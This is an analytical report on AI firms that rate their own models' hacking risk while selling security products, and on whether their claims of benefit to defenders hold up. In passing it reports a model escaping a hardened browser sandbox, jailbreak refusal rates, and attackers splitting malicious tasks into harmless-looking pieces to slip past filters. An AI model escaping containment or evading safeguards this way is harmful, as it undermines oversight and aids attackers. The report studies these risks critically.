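# AI developers that sell security products, and how far to trust their claims of benefit to defenders

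## How one company comes to judge hacking risk and sell protection from it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft build AI models that can find weaknesses in software and, in some cases, exploit them. Each company judges how dangerous its own models would be in the hands of hackers, under rules it wrote itself, and each sells products that protect customers against hackers. When these companies explain why they are releasing a model with hacking skills, they often add a defender-benefit claim, which is a statement that the model helps the people who defend computer systems. The company making the claim has a conflict of interest, because it must judge impartially but gains from one answer.

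### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. An exploit is a working method of attacking through that flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Patching takes a good deal of human work. Someone has to notice the problem and report it to the maintainer, the person who looks after the program. The maintainer has to check that the report is not a false positive, meaning that the vulnerability is real, and then write the fix. The patch protects only the users who install it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no patch for it exists.

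A case from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how similar attack and defence can be. Project Glasswing is a programme, announced in April 2026, that gives approved organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview for security work. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. Anyone able to connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have used the flaw to crash it remotely. Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers patched it, but a criminal with the same model could have found it the same way and exploited it without telling anyone.

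Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI (*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, 2026), both argue that a model dangerous in attackers' hands is valuable to defenders, because the two groups use some of the same methods. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by an independent writing team, supports that premise. It finds that methods such as automated vulnerability discovery underlie both defensive systems and attackers' tools.

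Attackers and defenders need only partly the same skills. Both look for flaws, but attackers need working exploits, which defenders write only sometimes, to prove that a flaw matters, and only defenders need patches. A model can improve at one of these tasks without improving at another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which models had to find a new flaw in fully patched open-source programs and develop it towards an attack. Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of trials, against 80.0% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 79.4% for another Anthropic model, Opus 5. But it seized control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. On this test, Mythos 5.1 was better than the other two at attacking but no better at finding flaws, the part of the skill that defenders share. So even if "the same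 skill serves both sides", a gain in hacking ability does not necessarily bring defenders an equal gain.

### From a test result to a release

A cyber risk judgement is a developer's published conclusion about how much its model could help attackers and what safeguards that requires. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four companies belong, describes the usual way to reach one. The developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might attack what and at which step AI would help them most. It then tests the model, sometimes with puzzles in which the model must break into a prepared system, sometimes on simulated networks, and in a few cases through controlled trials that compare people working with and without the model. Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold, a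 level of ability at which its own safety framework calls for more safeguards or for holding the model back.

Each company words its threshold differently. The Frontier Model Forum collected them as they stood in January 2026:

| Company | What a model must be able to do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by finding new chains of zero-day exploits |
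| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft | High: give fairly unskilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or help experts beat hardened targets in new ways |
| OpenAI | High: remove the bottlenecks that keep attacks from scaling up. Critical: build zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a bare goal |

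The two recurring worries in these definitions are that a model will turn novices into capable attackers and that it will run whole attacks alone. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant", and that nobody yet knows which combination of test results shows that a model has reached a threshold.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence in 2026. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, gave the evidence that decided the matter. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did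 far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain hostile web pages, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and launch for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more requests. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then judged the remaining risk acceptable under its framework and released Astra on 3 September, with a summary in its *Safety overview* (2026) and a full system card. A system card reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards,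 and the developer decides what to include.

The Frontier Model Forum tells firms to weigh the benefits to defenders when they decide whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are enough. Its list of safeguards also includes programmes that give vetted defenders stronger access. The same benefit can therefore count twice, as a reason to tolerate a risk and as a means of reducing it. In its account of Astra's protections against misuse, OpenAI calls helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach", but it gives only a refusal rate on the risk side and no figure for what defenders gain.

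### Builder, judge and seller

Anthropic fills all three roles in its September system card. It presents a model it has built, assigns the model to a risk tier, and mentions that the model powers Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. Writing about tests of safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum says that a company's own staff know the model best but may have blind spots "due to organizational biases".

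Anthropic's roles as judge of risk and seller of protection also overlap in its rules on access. It offers one underlying model in two forms: Fable, with strict safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos, with looser ones, for organisations that pass its vetting. But *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that business customers outside the vetting programme can use the newest Mythos through Claude Security. The product limits what they can do with it, and those limits may well be enough, but Anthropic decides whether they are while also selling the subscription.

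Commercial incentives could distort what such a company publishes in four ways. First, the company might overstate danger to sell protection. Signs of this in a launch announcement would be large totals of flaws that outsiders can't yet inspect, or test results quoted without their conditions, next to an offer of help. The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials (98%), and Anthropic discloses that the test setup lacked the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence. An advertisement that quoted the 98% without that condition would clearly overstate the danger.

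The company might also understate danger so that it can release a model. Evidence of this would be in system cards, in tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability or thresholds that seem to rise as models improve. Bengio and colleagues note reports that outside teams drew more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured.

Anthropic's risk tiers show how hard this distortion is to diagnose. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet for cyber tasks but places it in the lower of two tiers, because the upper tier requires a model to run entire operations alone and to develop novel offensive capabilities. Yet the January threshold in the table gave new zero-day exploit chains as an example of what would qualify, and in April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days and built many exploits without human steering. A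 suspicious reader will conclude that Anthropic raised the threshold, but the difference could also be innocent, since the two definitions come from different company policies and a model that can write an exploit cannot necessarily run a campaign. The same day Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 card, OpenAI put Astra in its top category under a definition that autonomous zero-day exploits alone can satisfy, so the two companies' labels do not measure the same thing.

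The tier definitions contain no score that would settle the question. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the risk categories in Anthropic's main safety policy. He calls the assessments "a function of vibes" and, on biological risk, asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. He also thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

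Overstating the benefit would look more like ordinary marketing. A developer could report how many flaws its model found but not how many were real, how many were fixed or how many users installed the fixes. It could compare a new model only with its previous one, not with the tools defenders already have. It could also rely on praise from partners with something to gain. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing's participants and published partners' early findings in the same announcement. Those findings may be accurate, but they came from organisations that received the model on favourable terms.

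The last distortion, leaving out burdens and risks that fall on others, is the hardest to spot because there is no claim to check. Maintainers spend hours sorting reports. Users stay exposed between the disclosure of a flaw and the day they install the patch. Smaller organisations may lack the staff to pass a vetting process, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and then lose access to the defensive tools. Developers do admit to some of this. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, partly so that maintainers could cope with the change. By donating, Anthropic in effect acknowledged the burden on maintainers, but it did not estimate how large that burden is.

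### What the conflict predicts

The first two distortions push risk judgements in opposite directions. A company selling protection gains when customers believe that hackers with AI are formidable, while a company with a model to release gains when the model looks manageable. Knowing only that this conflict exists isn't enough to tell whether a given judgement is too high or too low. Astra's Critical rating could be wrong in either direction. It delayed OpenAI by weeks, but it also gave every buyer of security software reason to think OpenAI had an exceptionally capable product.

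Having a very capable model with very good safeguards suits the company best, so its claims about safeguards deserve closer scrutiny than its claims about raw ability. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than the older Opus 4.8, because automatic filters catch cyber requests and pass them to the older model, as they did consistently in its capability tests. A known weakness of such filters is that attackers can break a malicious task into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic tested for this kind of evasion and describes getting past the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Pogorelec reports that two months later the company recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said that the safeguards were as robust as before. Both statements can be true if the filters became more accurate. Customers will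 notice the drop in blocks, but they have little means of checking whether the safeguards are still as robust.

The company's conflict of interest is likely to bias its claims of benefit upward. Exaggerating what defenders gain and omitting the burdens on others both make the benefit look larger, and the company has no comparably strong commercial motive to understate it.

Even so, a motive to exaggerate does not show that anyone exaggerated. OpenBSD's maintainers could check its code to see whether it contained a 27-year-old flaw. For many flaws that still lacked a patch, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it does not reveal the text. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the hashes to verify that Anthropic had them in April. Developers are also in the best position to report on many points,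 since they can run a model without its safeguards before anyone else has access to it. A reader who dismissed everything they publish would lose much of the available evidence.

The conflict of interest should count for more when readers must take more of a claim on trust. Readers need very little trust to accept that a flaw was patched, but much more to accept OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", because checking it requires access to the model, a record of the attacks that testers tried, and agreement on what "sufficiently" means. Testing the model alone can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers, because that depends on which patches people installed and which attacks never happened.

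## What filings, prices and share movements show about the commercial stake

A conflict of interest distorts judgement more when more money is at stake. It is hard to find out how much money Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make, or expect to make, from security. The best clues are in documents the companies wrote for customers, recruits and shareholders. A company that badly misleads these readers can lose business or be sued, so the documents are good evidence of what it hopes to sell, but poor evidence of whether the product protects anyone.

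### Anthropic's products and prices

Anthropic launched Claude Code Security on 20 February 2026. A customer connects the tool to an online code repository and asks Claude to scan it. Older static analysis tools compare code with a database of rules and miss flaws that no rule describes. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026), Anthropic promised a tool that works more like a human researcher, following data through a program to find weak points. It ranks flaws by severity, explains each one and has a button that makes Claude write a patch. It was first available only to business subscribers, as a limited preview, though Anthropic promised open-source maintainers faster access.

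Its successor, Claude Security, does much the same work and also validates its findings. Anthropic's sales page first describes "a sobering year for cybersecurity" in which models improved faster than most defenders had planned for, then introduces the product. The warning may well be right, but security sales pitches usually open with one like it, and Anthropic built some of the models it is warning about.

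Anthropic charges for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Once participants have used up their free credits, the price is $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Reading 10 million tokens of code and writing 1 million tokens of analysis would therefore cost $250 plus $125, or $375, whether the model finds ten serious flaws, reports ten false positives or finds nothing. Customers who keep finding nothing will presumably stop paying, so revenue is loosely connected with usefulness, but fear of attack could also raise revenue.

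Participants in Glasswing can buy Mythos Preview directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are launch partners. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell their own security products, are also launch partners. Partner praise for the model therefore often comes from a company that distributes it or competes in the market it serves.

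Anthropic presented Glasswing in April as an urgent response to a dangerous model, and it has since become one level of a standing customer scheme. On 2 June, the Miami Herald reported, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with new members including operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, under which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its models with looser filters. Glasswing's members move into the level called Specialized Access.

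### OpenAI's partners and its sales plans

OpenAI introduced Aardvark, later renamed Codex Security, about four months before Claude Code Security appeared. SiliconANGLE found that the two products share many capabilities. OpenAI's tool also tests flaws in an isolated environment to estimate how hard they would be for a hacker to exploit.

OpenAI sells through other security companies as well. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, which invites firms to join its partner scheme, says a vendor can build OpenAI's models into a product, or its trained staff can use the models to do security work for clients. Firms apply, OpenAI contacts those whose plans fit, and its engineers help them build and test before launch. EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026) adds that the partner keeps control of the model and the end customer never gets direct access. Limiting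 how many people handle a model that could help attackers is a decent safety argument for this arrangement, but it also means that other companies pay the staff who sell OpenAI's models.

The page lists 16 partners, including Check Point, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Cisco is trying out Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, whose names echo the industry's terms for defenders (blue teams) and for testers who attack with permission (red teams). The page gives no prices or results. Each entry describes what a partner does with the models, without a figure for how much its customers' protection has improved.

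In the job advertisement *GTM Cyber Security Leader* ("GTM" stands for "go to market"), OpenAI seeks a sales executive to build and scale its "cybersecurity business", at a salary of $385,000 to $405,000 plus shares. The recruit will decide which customers to pursue, influence what the product teams build, and work with marketing staff and executives to help shape OpenAI's "cybersecurity narrative and thought leadership strategy". This shows that salespeople will help shape what OpenAI tells the public about cybersecurity. It is not evidence that they influence risk ratings, because none of the listed duties involves judging how dangerous a model is.

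Security also helps OpenAI sell its ordinary models. In October its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an Irish government summit that firms using cheap Chinese models were putting their security at risk (Constantin, 2026: *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security*). Constantin also noted that OpenAI's own models had broken into four Australian agencies. If customers accept Friar's argument, a reputation for security helps OpenAI sell all its products, and the company has more to lose by admitting a security failure.

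### The size of the stake

Friar expects cybersecurity to be a "huge business" for OpenAI within two years, according to a report in The Economist that EconoTimes cites. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* attributes much of the push to the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI also aims to make security bigger than coding, judging by the title of The Information's *OpenAI's Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*, which casts doubt on the plan.

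Coding tools have driven much of the recent growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, put OpenAI's revenue in September at more than $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion or more. A security business larger than coding would have to bring in many billions. Dotan and colleagues say nobody outside the companies knows how large the opportunity is. They also report that both companies need fast growth before their share sales, while some big customers have begun to watch what they spend on AI. Large security revenue is only a forecast, but the hope of it is enough to create a conflict of interest.

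One founder whom Dotan and colleagues interviewed suggested that the boom could be short. Many of the flaws the tools find are in old systems, so companies might spend heavily to clear that backlog and then need the tools less. If so, a tool that worked very well would shrink its own market. But Dotan and colleagues also cite a report by The Information that companies are moving their security budgets from older software to AI tools, which would make the new spending more lasting.

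Google and Microsoft were selling security products long before the current AI tools appeared. Google paid about $5.4 billion for the security firm Mandiant in 2022 and agreed in 2025 to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which protects cloud systems. Microsoft said in January 2023 that its security business had brought in more than $20 billion over the previous twelve months, which equals half of OpenAI's total annualized revenue in September 2026. The two older companies therefore have more security revenue to protect, but they built it without relying on claims that AI models are exceptional hackers. They also make operating systems and browsers, in which Mythos Preview found serious flaws, so better flaw-finding helps them defend their own products. But they could also lose customers to a rival's AI scanner.

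None of the four companies regularly publishes a clear figure for security revenue. Google reports security revenue within its cloud division, and Microsoft spreads it across several divisions. OpenAI is privately held and does not publish full accounts. EconoTimes describes the cybersecurity passages in Anthropic's share prospectus but gives no revenue for Claude Security. Security revenue is also hard to define. If a bank uses a general coding model to repair a flaw in its payment system, the sale could count as coding or as security.

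### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October is the most useful commercial document on the company. A company must file one before it first sells shares to the public, and US law makes it liable for important false statements. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that the regulator does not vouch for the contents. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic names cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity and describes how Claude Security examines code, sorts possible flaws and helps write fixes. EconoTimes says the company also warns that the ability to find weaknesses can be used to exploit them.

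The risk warnings in a company's filing need careful reading because the company has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of. Investors will find it harder to sue over a danger that it disclosed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of threats to the business in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic tells investors in the filing that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities", and it names malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as possible misuses of its own models.

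Readers disagree about whether the filing's risk disclosures make the danger look large or small. Nolan thinks they may be the wildest any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Nolan compares Anthropic with other firms selling shares, while Mowshowitz compares the filing with Anthropic's mission and with the catastrophes he fears. On either reading, Anthropic chose its emphasis for an audience that wanted to hear about both profits and liabilities, and a customer reading about Claude Security gets a different emphasis.

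Anthropic's legal form somewhat offsets its commercial incentive. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its directors may therefore give up security revenue for the sake of safety, but the form doesn't oblige them to do so in any particular case, and it doesn't reduce what the company gains from selling security products.

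The economist Dean Baker draws a harsher conclusion from the filing. In *Anthropic Promises to Send the Market for Anti-Virus Software Booming* (2026), he argues that by helping hackers, AI will force businesses and governments to spend enormous sums on defence, just as the internet created the need for antivirus software. Some of the demand that AI companies are counting on may come from this spending.

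Suppose a hospital expects to lose $1 million a year to hackers. AI raises the expected loss to $3 million, and an AI security product reduces it to $1.5 million. It would make sense for the hospital to pay up to $1.5 million a year for the product. The seller could truthfully report that the customer is satisfied and that the product halved its expected losses, even though the hospital is worse off than before AI by $500,000 a year plus whatever it paid.

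Anthropic has a serious answer, which is that the example uses the wrong baseline. Its announcement of Glasswing argued that skills like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. If attackers were going to get such tools from someone else anyway, the hospital would lose $3 million without the product, so buying it leaves the hospital better off at any price below $1.5 million. The strength of this answer depends on how much sooner attackers get such tools because of one developer's work, which sales figures don't show.

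### What the companies give away

Anthropic's and OpenAI's free and subsidised offers are evidence that the companies are not acting only for profit, though the headline amounts overstate what they give up. Anthropic's credits of up to $100 million would be about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 organisations in the first round of Glasswing, if shared equally. At the prices above, the full amount would pay for about 267,000 scans of the size in the example. But the credits are for Anthropic's own product, so they cost the company the computing power, which is presumably less than the list price. They also get large organisations used to a model they will later pay for.

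Cash donations have no such discount. Anthropic gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which works out to about $7.6 million an hour. At that rate the company takes in the $4 million in roughly half an hour, and the full $100 million in about 13 hours. The money may still matter a great deal to the recipients, since open-source groups tend to have small budgets, but it isn't large enough to be much evidence of Anthropic's motives.

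OpenAI promised far more on 3 September, when it committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The first recipients are to be American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Many of them probably could not afford such help at full price, and an attack on them could harm many people. The sum equals about nine days of OpenAI's revenue at September's rate. It too consists largely of OpenAI's own products and services, and "subsidised" may mean that recipients still pay part of the price.

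On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk, and warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread in the coming months. Eight days later, Dotan and colleagues described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "out selling" its security offer. A buyer could easily see the release, the warning and the discount as one campaign. A more generous reading is that a company that believes attacks are coming ought to warn people and help those least able to protect themselves. More than 100 companies had joined in a similar warning the week before, which lends this reading some support, although the five that The Straits Times names (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon) all sell AI or security products.

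Anthropic also scans participating open-source projects for free. EconoTimes reports that no person checks or sorts the findings before the maintainers receive them, and Anthropic warns that some may be wrong, so the maintainers have to check the results themselves.

Withholding Mythos Preview was probably the most expensive thing Anthropic did, and its cost is the hardest to estimate. In April the company had a model with a price and obvious demand, and it declined to sell it to the general public. To estimate the loss, an outsider would need to know how many customers would have bought Mythos Preview and how many of them bought another Anthropic model instead. The loss also depends on how much computing power Anthropic had. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. If capacity was already tight in the spring, a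 general release would have taken some of it from other paying customers, so holding the model back cost less than it seems.

Anthropic also intended the restriction to be temporary. Its *Defend at the pace threats now demand* describes the preview as a way of learning how to release the capability broadly, and by September the company was selling Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1. Meanwhile, the publicity helped the whole market. Dotan and colleagues cite The Information's finding that the announcement of Mythos set off the rush for AI security tools. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that cared only about the next quarter would have sold the model at once, but it is as consistent with a long-term commercial strategy as with caution.

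### The share-price falls of February

Investors reacted to Claude Code Security on the day it appeared, 20 February. SiliconANGLE reported that evening that CrowdStrike shares had closed down almost 8% and Cloudflare shares a little over 8%, with smaller or unspecified falls at several other security companies. *Anthropic主打AI安全，能带动美股网安股上涨吗？* (日常记账簿, 2026), a Sina Finance column on whether Anthropic's share sale would lift security stocks, gives lower figures of 6.5% for CrowdStrike and more than 6% for Cloudflare, and says security companies lost over $10 billion in combined value. The lower figures probably date from earlier in the trading day. SiliconANGLE's are closing prices, so they are the better ones to use.

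A raw fall of 8% doesn't reveal how much of the fall the launch caused, because shares move every day for all sorts of reasons. Economists deal with this by means of an event study. They first use past data, often from the previous year, to work out how a company's shares usually move with the market. From that they predict what the shares would have done on the day if nothing special had happened, and they subtract the prediction from what the shares really did. The difference is called the abnormal return:

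abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their average daily drift when the market stands still.

For illustration, if α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rose 0.5% that day, the model predicts a gain of 1.2 × 0.5%, or 0.6%, for CrowdStrike. If CrowdStrike's fall is taken as 8.0%, the abnormal return is −8.0% − 0.6%, or −8.6%, so the launch would look slightly worse for the company than the raw figure suggests. If the market had fallen 3% instead, the model would have predicted a loss of 3.6%, and the abnormal return would be −4.4%, about half as large. Neither SiliconANGLE nor 日常记账簿 adjusts February's falls for the market's movement, so their figures are raw returns.

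The analyst also has to check whether the abnormal return is unusually large. If CrowdStrike's shares typically differ from the prediction by 2.5 percentage points on an ordinary day, a gap of 8.6 points is more than three times the usual size and unlikely to be chance. That would still not prove that Anthropic's product caused it. Other news may have come out the same day, and software investors were already nervous. SiliconANGLE notes that another Anthropic launch had set off a sell-off earlier in the month. Comparing CrowdStrike with software companies in general would adjust for some of that nervousness, but using other security companies would also remove much of the effect under study, because their shares were falling for the same reason.

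### Why a falling share price is not a measure of protection

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future. If a careful event study confirmed that Claude Code Security caused an 8.6% fall in CrowdStrike's share price, it would mean that investors expected CrowdStrike to earn less, which could happen for several reasons. Customers might switch to a better scanner and suffer fewer break-ins. They might also switch to a cheaper one that was no better, be misled by marketing and end up less safe, or stay with CrowdStrike and use Anthropic's product to negotiate a discount. Only the first of these outcomes would improve defenders' protection.

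Investors had little evidence to tell these futures apart. The product was a limited preview on its first day, so nobody outside Anthropic could have known how many flaws its customers would fix. OpenAI had been offering a similar tool for months, so if investors had been weighing the technology dispassionately, the share price should already have reflected some of the damage before Anthropic's announcement.

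The same shares fell in February and again in March, for different reasons. In February, investors worried that AI would protect customers so well that they would no longer need the older vendors. 日常记账簿 attributes the March sell-off, which followed a leak of details about Claude Mythos, to a fear that AI would find zero-days faster than conventional defences could respond. The first outcome would be good for defenders and the second bad, so a fall in these shares does not by itself show whether AI helps defenders.

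Shares in security companies rose in October. Zscaler gained 23% in five trading days and Palo Alto Networks 11% in a week, around the time Anthropic filed its prospectus. The column attributes the rise to excitement about AI, official warnings, and a serious flaw that a researcher had found with AI help in PHP, the language behind much of the web. The wider market also rose on the day of the filing, so part of the gain may have been unrelated to security. But if the column is right, alarming news about attacks was by then making security companies more valuable.

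February's share-price falls are better evidence about the developers' commercial stake. They suggest that investors thought an AI company could take a meaningful amount of business from established security vendors, which gives an AI company a reason to want such a product to succeed. They don't show how much it would gain, because part of whatever CrowdStrike lost would go to its customers as lower prices, and Anthropic had no listed shares whose rise could be compared with the fall. The prediction that AI companies and security vendors would simply compete also looks weaker now. By April CrowdStrike was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and both it and Cloudflare now appear on OpenAI's list of partners, selling products that run partly on the models that were expected to replace them.

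## What developers have published in support of the benefit to defenders

Sales plans and share prices show what Anthropic and OpenAI hope to earn from security. Both companies rely mainly on documents they wrote themselves as evidence that defenders also benefit.

OpenAI wrote in *Daybreak* (2026), its 22 June announcement of new security tools, that vulnerability reports, "on their own, do not protect anyone". That is a fair standard for judging both companies' figures, most of which do not count patches that users have installed.

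### The claims and the releases they support

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it called the programme a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. It described three flaws that Mythos Preview had found and maintainers had since patched, and said there were thousands more. This benefit to defenders was the reason to let anyone outside Anthropic use the model, but access was limited because the model was also dangerous. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits was a primary reason for choosing Glasswing over a general release.

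Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument for the benefit in a technical post from the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They predict that attackers could gain at first if developers release such models carelessly, but that defenders will win in the long run because they can fix bugs before new code ships. They reason from the history of fuzzers, which are programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of protecting open-source software.

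The comparison with fuzzers is weak in one respect, because a fuzzer only produces a crash, and turning a crash into an exploit has usually taken an expert. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. If the model can also do the expert's part of the attack, the history of fuzzers is a less reliable guide. Carlini and colleagues do warn about the short term, but that warning is also the argument for Glasswing, so it may add less to their credibility than an admission against interest would.

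Anthropic had promised to report on the programme within 90 days, and it published first results after 45, on 22 May. It cited those results on 2 June when it enlarged the programme (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then it hoped for a "permanent" advantage for defenders. It also forecast that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which would make a head start for defenders more valuable. In September OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test on which Mythos Preview had been the strongest model in May. This gives the forecast some support, but OpenAI is only one company, and it suspected that Astra had been trained on some of the answers.

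OpenAI took nearly the opposite view of access, arguing in its April action plan that confining such models to a very small number of approved partners "misses the central challenge", since criminals will use whatever tools they can get. It proposed expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that vets users more strictly if they want a more powerful or less restricted model. OpenAI said it was "confident" that AI can shift the balance towards defence. The plan's only usage figure that concerns security is that people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. That shows demand for help. To show that ChatGPT protects people, OpenAI would need to know how often it answered correctly and what people did next, because a false reassurance could leave someone worse off than no answer.

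Each company's theory of who should have access fits the programme it was running at the time. Either company may have believed the theory first and built the programme to match, but even then the theory isn't separate evidence that the programme works.

The table compares seven documents from the two companies. Neither company states beside its claim in any of them that it stands to earn money if readers believe the claim.

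| Document | Benefit claimed | Evidence of benefit | Release it supports | Security offers named; financial interest stated? | Outside check of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Glasswing announcement, 7 April | "Durable advantage" for defenders | Three patched flaws; "thousands" more | Limited release to partners | Glasswing, with prices; no | Maintainers patched the three examples |
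| Carlini and colleagues, 7 April | Defenders win in the long run | Case studies; 198 reviewed reports | The same limited release | Glasswing, Cyber Verification Program; no | Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed reports |
| Anthropic, first results, 22 May | Key defenders get ahead of attackers | Over 10,000 partner findings; 75 serious open-source flaws patched | Wider Glasswing, later a general release | Claude Security, Cyber Verification Program; no | Six security firms checked some open-source findings |
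| Anthropic, expansion, 2 June | Hope of a "permanent advantage" | Repeats the 10,000 | About 150 more organisations | Claude Security; no | None reported |
| OpenAI, action plan, April | AI can shift the balance towards defence | 15 million scam queries a month | Tiered access for many defenders | Trusted Access for Cyber, ChatGPT; no | None reported |
| OpenAI, Daybreak expansion, 22 June | Faster patching for every organisation | Over 500,000 findings counted as fixed; test scores | Full GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders | Codex Security, Daybreak; no | Maintainers merged dozens of patches |
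| OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 1 September | Helping defenders is a "central pillar" of safety | No figures | Release of Astra | Daybreak Blue; no | None reported |

Readers can infer a developer's commercial interest from the product names and prices, so leaving it unstated hides little. They have more trouble telling who chose the figures. OpenAI's job advertisement showed that the company wants a sales executive to help shape what it tells the public about cybersecurity.

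Test results that show regulators how much harm a model could do can also show approved customers how capable the product is. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI published a chart of exploit-building results that helped justify the Critical rating, and noted under the chart that the results reflect what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access. On the launch page for *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a later security model, OpenAI put a button for joining Daybreak next to the link to the system card.

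Google and Microsoft appear in the Glasswing documents only as partners. Anthropic cites Microsoft's expectation that its patch releases will keep growing for some time as a sign that fixes are reaching users faster, but larger releases could equally mean that more flaws have been found. As partners and distributors, the two companies are poorly placed to act as outside checks on Anthropic. The documents in the table also provide no basis for judging the claims that Google and Microsoft make about their own models.

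### What the ten thousand flaws are

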